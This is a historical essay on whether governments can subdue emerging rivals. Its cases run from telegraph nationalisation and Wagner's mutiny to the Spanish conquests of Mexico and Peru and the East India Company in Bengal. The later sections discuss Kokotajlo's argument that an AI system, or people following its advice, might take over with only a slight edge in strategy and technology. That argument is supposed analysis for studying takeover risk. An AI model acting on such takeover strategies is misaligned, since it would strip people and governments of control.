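Britain nationalised its telegraph companies by buying them. Newspapers and merchants had complained about the companies' high charges and patchy coverage, and in 1868 Parliament authorised the Post Office to buy them. A second act in 1869 gave the Post Office a monopoly, and it took over the network early in 1870. It paid a generous price of twenty years' net profits. The companies controlled the fastest means of communication in the country but had never tried to use it to govern anyone, so the purchase is evidence that the state could absorb a strategic capability, but not that it could defeat a challenger.

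The United States took control of nuclear technology before private companies could acquire their own. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, transferred the wartime bomb programme from the army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. It also gave the government ownership of fissile material and the plants that produced it, and restricted the sharing of nuclear information. Congress first let private companies own reactors in 1954, and only under licence. The law was easier to impose because the government had paid for the programme and already owned most of what it nationalised. The act was less effective against other governments. It ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, but Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

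China's government restrained Ant Group when the company was already large. Ant, which ran the payment app Alipay, planned to raise about $34 billion in November 2020, in what would have been the world's largest share sale. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to start. Regulators later made Ant restructure as a financial holding company, and Ma gave up voting control in 2023. Regulators also had financial reasons to worry about Ant's fast-growing lending business, so it is hard to tell how much the speech mattered.

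The United States had leverage over Libra, Facebook's planned digital currency, because the companies Libra needed did business there, even though the currency was meant to operate across borders under an association based in Geneva. Facebook announced Libra in June 2019. That October, two US senators warned Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, which had signed up as partners, that taking part could bring closer scrutiny of their other payment business. All three withdrew within days. The association scaled back its plans and renamed the currency Diem, but it never won over US regulators and sold its assets in January 2022 without having launched the currency.

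The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company with tens of thousands of fighters, is a better test than these companies, none of which had an army or was trying to replace a government. On 10 June 2023 the defence ministry told volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, refused. On 24 June his men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove towards Moscow, shooting down several aircraft. He called off the advance the same day under a deal brokered by the president of Belarus, in which the Russian government agreed to drop the charges against him. He died in a plane crash two months later, and the Kremlin denied any role in it. Some of his fighters signed contracts with the state, others went to Belarus or home, and the defence ministry took over much of Wagner's business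 in Africa.

The timing fits Luo's model well, since Prigozhin rebelled a week before a deadline that would have left him much weaker. The outcome supports only a weak version of the leverage claim. The government broke up an armed challenger and absorbed much of what was left, but it had also financed Wagner and let it grow, and it failed to prevent the mutiny or to stop the column before it had covered most of the road to Moscow. Prigozhin also said that he wanted to remove the military leadership, not the president, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if he had tried to take power.

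A government can also have enough force to act but lack the legal right to use it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that the president could not seize the mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Truman gave them back, and the workers went on strike for about seven weeks. The ruling limited the president more than the state as a whole, because Congress could have authorised a seizure, just as Parliament had authorised the telegraph purchase. A president can therefore be unable to use leverage that the government has in principle if the legislature is slow or opposes the plan.

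American politicians have begun to discuss partial government ownership of AI companies. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece, says Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of the large AI companies. It also cites press reports that officials had held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about federal shareholdings or a share of profits. The piece objects that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, and it prefers broad taxes and general rules. A large enough voting stake lets a government give a company orders, while a share of profits only brings in money.

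### When leverage fails

A government may discover a rival only after the rival has become too strong to be worth subduing. The government in the earlier example starts with 90 units and will end up with 60 if it waits. If it discovers the danger only when it is down to 75, and subduing the stronger rival would now use up 20, acting would leave it with 55, so it does better to accept the 60. It would have acted if it had known about the rival from the start, so the two outcomes differ only because of information.

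Rivals have good reason to cause this kind of delay. Fearon notes that states sometimes conceal their capabilities to avoid making themselves vulnerable or to keep the advantage of a first strike. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were convinced they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake without giving away its plans, and the Russians would have had little reason to believe it anyway. New power centres can also hide, for example behind encryption or trade secrets. Singh and Reuel mention that OpenAI declined to publish the size, hardware and training compute of GPT-4, which makes outside oversight harder. But a group that needs thousands of recruits or customers cannot stay completely hidden, because it has to tell people that it exists.

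A government may recognise that a rival is dangerous and still need it. Russia tolerated Wagner partly because it needed Wagner's men for the battle of Bakhmut in Ukraine. Elected politicians can also come to depend on armed groups for votes. *The Monopoly of Violence* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos, 2013) found that Colombia's paramilitaries tended to persist where they delivered votes to presidential candidates with preferences similar to their own. The effect was larger in areas where the candidate would otherwise have done less well. Votes in the legislature also suggested a possible exchange of favours. The president had the army but gained from leaving the paramilitaries in these areas alone.

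Economic dependence can have the same effect without any secret bargain. Singh and Reuel report that the technology industry contributed 17.7% of Singapore's GDP in 2024, and argue that such dependence lets companies deter strict rules just by threatening to leave. A government can also depend on a company for equipment, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a recent example of conflict between a government and a supplier. The supplier usually depends on the government too, because it wants to be paid, so leverage depends on which side could replace the other sooner.

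The five-step argument treats the government as a single decision-maker, but governments contain factions, and one of them may prefer the new power centre to its colleagues. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three power holders who share the spoils of an authoritarian regime. Two of them may join forces against the third even though both foresee that they will turn on each other afterwards. For the same reason, a minister might help a militia against a rival minister while knowing that the militia will be the next problem. Civilian leaders may also keep their army too weak to defeat rebels because they fear that a stronger army would intervene in politics.

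Division can lead a government to use too much force as well as too little. In another of Powell's 2006 models, a faction in office chooses war when the country would do better to settle, because winning improves the faction's chances of staying in power. A government like this might attack a harmless company or movement to help itself stay in power, so the attack would be weak evidence that the target had become a threat.

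The telegraph companies could not take their wires and poles abroad, but a software company can move its staff, money and code. Singh and Reuel list relocation to countries with weaker rules among the ways companies escape oversight. Yet American pressure reached Libra, which was outside the United States from the start, because it needed American partners. Relocation also puts a company under another government, which may gain leverage as the first loses it. Power then shifts more between states than from states to companies. Governments in general can therefore keep leverage after such a move, but not every existing government keeps its own.

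Finally, a rival can grow faster than a government can decide. Chinese authorities stopped Ant's share sale ten days after Ma's speech, while Britain took about two years to pass its telegraph laws and take over the network. Two years was fast enough for Britain because telegraph networks grew slowly, but even ten days might be too slow against a group planning a surprise attack. A government can gain time with temporary measures, such as freezing a bank account or suspending a licence while it decides what to do. Officials who can do this without waiting for a court are better protected against new power centres, but they can also use the same powers against a newspaper.

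## Did new weapons keep existing rulers in place?

Gunpowder weapons reached nearly every ruler in Europe, and later most of the lords of Japan and the chiefs of Hawaii and New Zealand. Government as an institution benefited greatly from guns, but most of the individual rulers who acquired them eventually lost their independence, usually to a neighbour who also had guns.

### Cannon and the cost of war

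A medieval lord with good stone walls could defy his king for months, since a besieging army often ran out of food or money before the castle did. Cannon ended this after about 1400. Fortresses that had once withstood year-long sieges could now fall within hours (Gennaioli and Voth, *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, 2015). Italian engineers responded with the trace italienne, a system of brick-covered earthen bulwarks that could withstand cannon fire but was enormously expensive to build.

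The historian Geoffrey Parker put these fortresses at the centre of the "military revolution", a term that Michael Roberts had introduced in the 1950s for changes in infantry tactics. In Parker's account, an attacker needed a large army to surround a modern fortress and had to pay it throughout the siege. Rulers also began to drill their soldiers year-round. France had about 57,000 soldiers and sailors in 1550 and 268,000 in 1780, while Austria's total rose from 9,000 to 253,000. Few private groups could match these forces. Even the smaller ships of the eighteenth-century English navy cost more than the capital of the largest industrial companies.

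Bean (1973), in *War and the Birth of the Nation State*, argued that siege artillery favoured large states because it raised the fixed cost of defence, which a ruler has to pay whatever the size of his territory. If adequate walls and guns cost 8 units of money, a king with 90 units has 82 left for soldiers and a lord with 10 has 2. The king can then hire 41 times as many soldiers as the lord, instead of 9 times as many.

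Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that the modern state grew out of the offices rulers set up to raise money for increasingly expensive wars, and that rulers who failed to raise it lost their territory to those who succeeded. The number of European states fell, though by how much depends on what counts as a state. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018) gives between 80 and 500 in 1490 and about 30 in 1890. Over the same period, the population of the typical state grew from about 300,000 to 7.7 million. Even if every state of 1890 had already existed in 1490, between 60% and 94% of the states of 1490 had disappeared.

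### Did money win battles?

Bernardino de Mendoza, a sixteenth-century Spanish soldier and diplomat, thought victory would go to "whoever possesses the last escudo". Gennaioli and Voth modelled when this would be true and how rulers would respond. In their model, two rulers each decide how far to centralise tax collection, which means buying off or fighting the local nobles who have been keeping the revenue. The taxes pay for armies, and the winner of a war takes over the loser's revenue.

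If money matters little in battle, a poor ruler has almost an even chance against a rich one and more to gain, so the poor attack the rich. Neither has much reason to build a tax system that an enemy may capture. If money matters a great deal, the ruler of a fairly united country builds up his revenue and attacks. The ruler of a divided country gives up, because his chance of victory is too small to justify overcoming his nobles.

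Gennaioli and Voth collected 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800 and compared the tax revenues of the two sides. Before 1650, the side with more revenue won fewer than half of its battles, and a bigger lead in revenue didn't help. After 1650, it won more often, and its chances rose with the size of its lead. Over the whole period, an increase of one standard deviation in the revenue ratio went with a rise in that side's chance of winning from 54.5% to 62.8%. Having a larger population made no systematic difference, which suggests that success depended on the ability to tax it.

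The evidence for a turning point in 1650 is weaker than it looks. The regressions that control for allies and naval battles include only 38 battles before 1650, compared with 215 after. The estimated effect of revenue on victory is about 40% larger in the later period, but the early estimate is so imprecise that the true effect may have been just as large then. The later estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the correlations fit their theory, not proving causation. A state that had won earlier wars would have had more territory to tax, so victory probably also raised revenue.

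Rulers diverged in their ability to tax. Between 1500 and 1780, English revenue per head rose from 1.5 to 15.5 times the daily urban wage, while Ottoman revenue per head fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times. Poland collected half as much as England in 1500 and a twentieth as much in 1780. Polish kings could buy the same cannon as anyone else, but reform needed the unanimous consent of an assembly of nobles, and Poland's neighbours eventually divided up the country.

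The evidence here only partly supports the access claim. The rulers with the most complementary resources gained the most, as the claim predicts, but the ranking changed. Spain had the largest forces of the major powers with figures for 1550, but by 1780 only the Dutch Republic had smaller ones. The decisive resource was a tax system that domestic rivals could not block. Some rulers built one after the guns arrived, and others never managed to.

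### The tournament

Rulers also spent money on improving their weapons. In *Cliometric Approaches to War*, Eloranta and Hoffman conclude that technological innovation and repeated warfare left Europeans with a comparative advantage in violence. To explain this advantage, Philip Hoffman argues in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that European rulers competed in a tournament. His model uses the ratio formula with m at 1, but adds a fixed cost of taking part and lets the cost of raising resources differ between rulers. That cost is partly political, since taxes can cause revolts.

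If the prize is worth P, and a unit of military effort costs one ruler c₁ and the other c₂, the first ruler wins with probability c₂/(c₁ + c₂). After paying for his effort, he can expect to gain:

P × [c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)]²

A ruler fights only if his expected gain exceeds the fixed cost of having an army, a navy and tax collectors. If the prize is 90 and the fixed cost is 15, two rulers with equal costs each expect to gain 22.5, so both fight. A ruler whose costs are twice his rival's expects only 10, so he does not fight. If the fixed cost rises to 25, even rulers with equal costs prefer peace.

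Hoffman argues that weapons improve when rulers fight often, spend heavily on gunpowder and can learn from their own mistakes and their enemies' successes. Western Europe had several rulers who faced similar costs of war, valued glory and territory highly, and didn't bear most of the losses themselves. Chinese rulers had gunpowder first but had less reason to keep improving it, because China was usually much stronger than its neighbours and early guns were not much use against its most dangerous enemies, nomads on horseback. The resulting gap in weapons helped Europeans to conquer overseas.

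The tournament rewards whoever can raise money most cheaply, so it does not protect any particular ruler. The pressure that leads to better guns also removes losing rulers from power.

### The small states that survived

Some critics of the military revolution thesis question when the revolution began. Roberts dated it from sixteenth-century infantry tactics, Parker and William McNeill from fifteenth-century siege artillery, Jeremy Black from the flintlock musket after 1660, and Clifford Rogers from the Hundred Years War. If the revolution can begin in any of four centuries, almost any growth of states will seem to follow it. Separately, a contributor to the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that Tilly overestimated the coercive power of early modern rulers.

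Scott Abramson's finding that small states were more likely to survive is the most damaging objection. In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), he counted a unit as a state if it could tax, had its own executive and was free of foreign occupation. The average area of a state more than doubled between 1400 and 1790, to about 71,000 square kilometres, but a few very large states account for the increase. The median area fell from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 300 in 1790.

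Among states that had already existed for a century, larger states (at the 75th percentile of size) were about a third less likely to survive the next period than smaller ones (at the 25th). Abramson found no sign that this relationship changed during the military revolution, whichever period he looked at.

He attributes this to the market for soldiers. Until the French Revolution, a rich city could hire a German colonel or an Italian mercenary captain for the season and buy the same artillery as a king. Venice had 60% more revenue than France in the fifteenth century. Small states multiplied in the belt of trading towns from the Low Countries to northern Italy, while large ones formed where there were few towns.

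This is compatible with Bean's idea of a fixed cost, but it changes the account of who could afford it. If wealth mattered more than size, a small territory full of merchants could afford walls that a large, poor one could not. Abramson's results do undermine the idea that gunpowder itself eliminated Europe's small rulers, because so many remained after three centuries of cannon. Much of the fall in Tilly's count came later. In 1803, after French victories, a single settlement abolished more than a hundred small states in the Holy Roman Empire.

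### Japan, Hawaii and New Zealand

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war between regional lords. Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades most of the important lords had gunners. Oda Nobunaga, who had begun with part of one province, used guns especially well. In 1573 he drove out the last Ashikaga shogun, the military ruler who was supposed to govern the whole country. One of Nobunaga's generals turned on him in 1582, and another, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who came from a peasant family, finished unifying Japan in 1590. After Hideyoshi's death, the lord Tokugawa Ieyasu took power from Hideyoshi's heir, and the Tokugawa shoguns ruled until the 1860s.

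The old central government therefore lost, and the winners included a minor lord and a peasant's son. Many other lords survived by submitting in time. They kept their lands and soldiers, but the Tokugawa later made them spend alternate years in the capital and leave their families there as hostages. The emperor kept his throne, as he had under the previous shoguns, but had little power.

Ordinary Japanese lost more than most lords did. Armed villagers and temple leagues had fought the unifiers for years, some of them with guns. In 1588 Hideyoshi ordered farmers to hand over swords, spears, bows and firearms, promising to use the metal for a great statue of the Buddha. He also gave a more practical reason in his edict: armed farmers were slow to pay taxes and likely to revolt. The "sword hunt" was incomplete, and villages in later centuries kept guns to protect crops from animals, but it helped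 make fighting the privilege of a hereditary class.

In Hawaii, where European ships first called in 1778, several rival chiefs acquired guns within about fifteen years. Kamehameha, the nephew of a former ruler of the largest island, controlled only part of that island in the 1780s. In 1790 he gained a captured schooner, its cannon and two British sailors, John Young and Isaac Davis, who fought for him and trained his men. By 1795 he had conquered every major island except Kauai and its neighbour Niihau. The defeated ruler of Oahu was killed as a human sacrifice. Storms and disease stopped two invasions of Kauai, and its ruler accepted Kamehameha as overlord in 1810 and went on governing the island.

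Kamehameha came from a ruling family but was not the strongest ruler when the guns arrived. His rivals on Maui and Oahu had muskets and foreign gunners too, so access alone can't explain his victory. He also had a large fleet of canoes, a reputation as a war leader, and chiefs who stayed loyal to him.

New Zealand's Musket Wars, fought mainly between about 1818 and the mid-1830s, did not make any chief king. The northern Ngāpuhi tribe had lost a battle in about 1807 despite having a few muskets, which took too long to reload. Their chief Hongi Hika visited England in 1820 and came home through Sydney with several hundred more muskets. He then attacked tribes that had hardly any. By common estimates, the wars killed around 20,000 people in a population of perhaps 100,000, though nobody counted at the time.

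The other tribes sold flax and food to European traders to buy muskets, and redesigned their fortified villages to resist gunfire. Once most had done so, attacking became more dangerous and the wars died down. Hongi had died of a bullet wound in 1828. Chiefs still governed tribes, but some tribes had lost their land or moved hundreds of kilometres. Ngāpuhi eventually lost its lead, but much of the damage was permanent, as in the earlier calculation where a group uses a year's advantage to take its rival's resources.

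Japanese lords and Hawaiian chiefs already collected taxes or tribute through officials, so a conqueror could take over this system and use the revenue to pay for the next campaign. A Māori chief had no tax collectors and depended much more on the consent of his kin. That may be why muskets led to a single ruler in Japan and Hawaii but not in New Zealand, although three cases are too few to be sure, and they also differed in geography, foreign traders and the ability of particular leaders.

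### Dynamite

Dynamite was the kind of cheap weapon Orwell expected to help the weak. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867, and mines and quarries everywhere used it. One person could carry enough to wreck a building. Johann Most, a German anarchist in the United States, took a job in an explosives factory and published a manual on bomb-making in 1885. Albert Parsons, an anarchist editor in Chicago, told the court that had convicted him after the Haymarket bombing of 1886 that dynamite was democratic because it made everybody equal. Some anarchists hoped that a few explosions would show workers how weak the state was and set off a revolution.

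Anarchist attacks did not bring down any government. The historian Richard Bach Jensen, who wrote the standard international history of the campaign against anarchist terrorism, estimates that these attacks killed only about 150 people outside Russia between 1880 and 1914. The anarchists who killed national leaders mostly used older weapons. They killed a French president with a dagger in 1894, and an Italian king in 1900 and an American president in 1901 with revolvers. In each case a successor took office within hours or days.

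The most successful bombers were the Russian revolutionaries of the People's Will, who killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881. Shortly before his death, he had approved a plan to consult elected representatives on new laws. His son abandoned the plan and that summer issued emergency rules that let officials banish suspects and close newspapers without a trial. He meant the rules to last three years, but the government kept renewing them until 1917. The assassination removed a ruler, strengthened the police and left the tsar's subjects with less influence than before.

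Other governments reacted similarly. In 1883 Britain created a police branch to deal with Irish bombers and rushed a law on explosives through Parliament in a day. In December 1893 France passed the first of several laws against anarchists, within days of a bombing in its Chamber of Deputies that killed nobody. The laws punished people for praising attacks as well as for planning them, and a third law, in 1894, took many cases away from juries. In 1898 delegates from 21 countries met in Rome to discuss common measures, including a standard system for describing suspects. In 1904 ten governments signed a secret agreement on expelling anarchists and exchanging information.

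Dynamite is good evidence that a cheap means of destruction does not give its users control, but it is weaker evidence that police were effective. Spain and Italy repressed anarchists harshly in the 1890s, and some of the assassins said they were avenging this. Most workers also had better options than bombs, such as unions and, increasingly, the vote.

### Did armies of citizens win rights?

Weapons may also have changed whom governments had to listen to. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski introduced the military participation ratio, the share of the population that a state uses for military purposes. He argued that societies become more equal as this share rises, because rulers need the cooperation of the people they arm. Where a few expensive specialists such as armoured knights do the fighting, rulers can ignore everyone else. He allowed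 that the effect also depends on how easily a government can suppress a revolt.

Alesina, Reich and Riboni make a related argument in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). They argue that when states began replacing mercenaries with conscripts in the late eighteenth century, elites had to make people willing to fight, so they provided more public goods and kept less of the revenue for themselves. Elites also used nation-building to make their populations more alike, which influenced what soldiers were willing to die for.

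In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) asked what made mass armies possible. Without railways, an army had to live off the land it crossed, and an army of millions would soon have starved. They gathered figures on army size and population for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, and compared each country with itself over time. They looked for abrupt changes in 1789, the year of the French Revolution; in 1859, when France first used railways on a large scale in war; and in 1970, around the time cruise missiles were becoming practical.

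Armies grew sharply after 1859 and shrank after 1970, in absolute numbers and relative to population, with no significant break in 1789. When Onorato and colleagues added the length of each country's railways and whether it had cruise missiles, these accounted for most of the two shifts. The railway result could arise because governments planning large armies built more railways, but the evidence they cite suggests that governments expecting war usually took over or rerouted railways without adding to their total length. They cite no similar evidence for cruise missiles. Armies were also growing before the railway. Rouanet and Piano note that the average army size among western Europe's great powers doubled between the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

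These results explain army size, but Andreski also argued that large armies brought political rights, and the evidence for that is mixed. Sweden introduced full conscription in 1901, suffrage campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote", and nearly all men got the vote by 1909. But women in New Zealand could vote in 1893 without being soldiers, and Stalin mobilised tens of millions of people in the Second World War without giving them any choice of government. Needing soldiers gives a ruler a reason to make concessions, but he may have easier ways of getting them to fight. If Andreski was right, though, precision weapons have weakened one of the claims that citizens had on their governments, because a state that fights with missiles needs fewer soldiers.

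Prussia's war with Austria in 1866 shows that new technology can affect governments in general, particular governments and citizens differently. Prussia sent its conscripts to the front by rail and won in seven weeks. Railways and rifles had made the state more powerful than ever. The kingdom of Hanover also had both, but it sided with Austria, and Prussia annexed it and deposed its king. In 1867 Hanover's men gained an equal vote for a new North German parliament, which could not choose the government. They also came under the Prussian parliament, whose electoral system gave the rich far more weight than the poor until 1918.

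## Have small groups with an advantage overthrown governments?

Prussia's victory over Hanover was unsurprising because Prussia had about ten times as many people. It is harder to explain how a few hundred Spaniards brought down the two largest states in the Americas. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies the future of AI, used these conquests to argue against the view that taking over the world requires more power than the rest of the world combined. On that view, a conqueror has to start as a great power, such as China or the United States, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while.

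Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a tiny fraction of the region's resources, knows little about it and quarrels internally. Its technology and cunning need to be only slightly better than its opponents'. He inferred that an AI system, or a group of people following its advice, might not need vastly superior weapons to take over.

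The cases don't fully support the conclusion, because conquering one region is easier than conquering the world. Cortés could bring in soldiers and horses from outside Mexico, but someone fighting the whole world would have no outside source of reinforcements.

### Mexico

In 1519 the Aztec Empire was an alliance of three cities, led by the Mexica of Tenochtitlan, an island capital with perhaps 200,000 inhabitants. The empire collected tribute from several million people but left most conquered towns under their own rulers. It surrounded Tlaxcala, an independent state that had fought it for decades.

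Hernán Cortés landed that spring with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He had sailed in defiance of Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba. The Tlaxcalans fought him at first, then decided he could be useful against the Mexica. In November Cortés entered Tenochtitlan with several thousand Tlaxcalans as the guest of the emperor, Moctezuma. He took Moctezuma hostage and gave orders through him for some months.

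Governor Velázquez tried to subdue Cortés before Cortés became too strong, as the leverage argument predicts. In 1520 he sent Pánfilo de Narváez with about 900 men to arrest Cortés. Cortés marched to the coast with fewer than 300 Spaniards, captured Narváez in a night attack and persuaded most of the defeated soldiers to join him, which more than doubled the number of Spaniards under his command.

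While Cortés was away, the men guarding Moctezuma massacred worshippers at a festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died during the fighting, and the Spanish and the Mexica each blamed the other for his death. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards fought their way out, losing at least several hundred of their own men and many more Tlaxcalans.

Tlaxcala sheltered the survivors. Smallpox, which probably arrived with Narváez's expedition, reached the capital that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor. Over the winter Cortés and his allies defeated or won over the towns around the lake, and native porters carried 13 small warships to the shore in pieces. By Kokotajlo's account, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors fought 80,000 to 300,000 defenders in the final assault. The city fell in August 1521.

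Spaniards therefore made up about 1% of the attacking army. In the ratio formula with m at 1, each of the original 500 men would have had to be worth between 160 and 600 Mexica warriors for the group to have an even chance alone. On the lowest estimates for each side, the native armies were evenly matched without the Spaniards.

*Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent histories and calls the old question of how a few Spaniards beat huge empires misleading. In one of them, Stefan Rinke treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among Mesoamericans, some of whom used the Spaniards for their own ends. The best-known book of this school is Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). Publishers Weekly's review of it described the conquest as in many respects a civil war between natives.

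If so, we need to explain how the smallest party in the winning coalition came to rule the others. The Spaniards could bring in reinforcements by sea, while epidemics kept killing their allies, who had also been one another's rivals. The Tlaxcalans did better than most, keeping their own local government and some privileges under Spanish rule, but Spain was more powerful than the neighbour they had helped to defeat.

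### Peru

The Inca Empire was larger and much more centralised. In the 1520s an epidemic, possibly smallpox, seems to have killed its emperor and his heir. Two of the emperor's other sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, then fought over the throne. Atahualpa had just won when Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 men.

Pizarro said he came in peace, and Atahualpa agreed to meet him in Cajamarca. Atahualpa entered the square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. Spaniards hidden in the surrounding buildings opened fire, charged on horseback, killed much of his retinue and captured him. His army was camped nearby but did not attack. Kokotajlo suggests that the strange weapons frightened the soldiers and that they feared for their emperor's life.

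Atahualpa kept governing from captivity for eight months and had Huáscar killed. His subjects collected a huge ransom in gold and silver while more Spaniards arrived, but Pizarro executed Atahualpa anyway in July 1533. Pizarro then took the capital, Cuzco, with help from Huáscar's supporters and from peoples who resented Inca rule, and installed another royal son, Manco, as a puppet emperor.

In 1536 Manco rebelled. He besieged fewer than 200 Spaniards and their native allies in Cuzco and wiped out four columns sent to relieve them. Dyck, citing a history by R. Alan Covey, reports that by then the Incas had captured horses and were forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. But Manco could not retake the city, and he withdrew to the mountains of Vilcabamba, where his successors held out until 1572. The Inca government lost its ruler in an afternoon and its capital within about a year, but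 it held some territory for four decades.

### What gave the invaders their advantage?

Guns probably mattered less than most people think. Restall writes, in a book passage reprinted by the history blog Far Outliers (2012), that Spaniards with firearms were lucky to fire one shot before using the gun as a club. He thought the steel sword was worth more than a gun, a horse and a war dog together, because it was longer and less brittle than the obsidian weapons of Mexico. The reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* thought his case was weaker when he disputed the superiority of Spanish weapons. Horses were valuable on open ground, but less so in mountain gorges, where Manco's men rolled boulders onto the relief columns.

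Kokotajlo argued that equipment was not enough. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his weapons, trained them and left. This is only a guess. Kamehameha did conquer most of Hawaii with foreign guns, but he already had a fleet and loyal chiefs, which 500 ordinary warriors would have lacked.

Kokotajlo thought the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had gained through experience. Spaniards had conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean before they reached Mexico, and Pizarro's plan resembled what Cortés had done. The Mexica and the Incas had never faced such an invasion. Restall's view that taking native rulers hostage was a normal Spanish practice fits this explanation well, because a normal practice is easier to learn than genius. Later victims could also anticipate it more easily.

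Seizing a ruler works only if people obey him while he is a prisoner. This made the Incas' centralised government, normally a strength, dangerous to them at Cajamarca. The Mexica were less obedient and eventually replaced Moctezuma. The Maya of Yucatán had no single ruler to capture, and the Spaniards needed about twenty years and several attempts to subdue most of the peninsula. One Maya kingdom to the south lasted until 1697.

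Disease is the most serious rival explanation. SuperSummary's guide to *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* puts it first among the five causes that Restall combines. The others are disunity among native peoples, steel, different ways of fighting, and a worldwide age of expanding empires. But disease doesn't explain why the invaders were European, because, as Philip Hoffman pointed out in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, invaders from China or the Middle East would have been just as resistant to smallpox.

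### Did the conquests need prior disarray?

Several readers objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. One of them, Matthew Barnett, argued that the cases therefore show only that a well-organised group can take over a society already in chaos, and that whatever caused the chaos deserves more attention. Kokotajlo at first conceded the point and added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. He withdrew the caveat after reading three histories of the conquests.

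He replied that disease cannot have evened the numbers, and that the necessary disarray is common. Even if disease had killed nine Mexica warriors in ten, the original 500 Spaniards would have been outnumbered by between 16 and 60 to one. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people loses more than nine-tenths of its power, because nobody is left to pass on orders. The second point was that an invader needs only a local faction willing to help it overthrow the government, and ordinary civil wars and periods of unrest produce many of those.

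Peru supports Barnett's argument, since the epidemic and the civil war came before Pizarro's conquest. Mexico is harder to judge. The empire was not in chaos when Cortés entered its capital and seized its emperor, so a small force could get that far without the help of disease. But the Mexica then drove him out, and he won only after smallpox had struck. We can't tell whether he would have won without smallpox, because it also killed many of his Tlaxcalan allies, and before his victory he had gained ships, reinforcements and new allies.

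Kokotajlo cites Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for the king of Portugal, as evidence that a small force can win even when its enemies are not in disarray. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannon, and no plague had weakened them. He took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515, but failed to take Aden in 1513. Kokotajlo attributes his success to local allies, somewhat better ships, armour and guns, and a century of Portuguese experience along the African coast.

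Afonso's victories are impressive, but they don't replace Mexico and Peru as evidence that small groups can overthrow governments. He took the capital of Malacca's sultan but never tried to conquer the large inland states, which survived. He was also a royal commander, so his victories shifted power between governments more than from governments to private groups.

Kokotajlo denied picking his cases to fit. He had not heard of Afonso when he began, but he expected to find a third conqueror like the other two and found one the same morning. He was looking only for successes, however, and there were more failures than he thought. Narváez, whom Cortés had captured, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. Hernando de Soto took about 600 men through the same region from 1539 and conquered nothing. Dyck also describes Pedro de Alvarado's march on the northern Inca lands in 1534,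 in which many people died in the snow of the Andes. The march ended when Alvarado found that other Spaniards had got there first.

The failures suggest that the invaders' weapons and experience were not enough without a rich, centralised state to take over and local enemies of that state to help them. They are still consistent with the claim that small groups occasionally win.

### A company conquers Bengal

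The English East India Company combined these conditions without an epidemic. Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), call it a company-state, meaning a for-profit trading firm whose charter let it wage war, make peace and govern. The historian Philip Stern, who coined the term, argued that the Company had acted like a government long before it ruled much territory. By 1677 it could raise troops, make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, and mint coins. In 1689 its directors told their officials in Bombay that revenue "must make us a nation in India".

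Bengal was part of the Mughal Empire, but by the 1750s its governor, the nawab, was practically independent. In 1756 the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah captured the Company's base at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured it, and in June 1757 he met the nawab's army at Plassey. Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, and the nawab had perhaps 50,000. But Clive had secretly agreed to make one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, the next ruler. Local bankers supported the plot. Mir Jafar held his troops back, and much of the nawab's army hardly fought.

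The new nawab owed the Company his throne and a great deal of money, and three years later it replaced him with Mir Qasim, who tried to rebuild an independent army and treasury. The Company defeated Mir Qasim and his allies, including the Mughal emperor, who in 1765 granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. This meant taxing 10 million people, twice the population of England, according to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022).

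The Company displaced the nawab's government, but Clive kept a nawab on the throne so that other Europeans, who might not accept the Company as ruler, would still pay what they owed. Bengal's people had no more influence over their new rulers than over the old ones. During the famine of 1769 and 1770, the Company kept collecting taxes while a large part of the population, perhaps millions of people, died.

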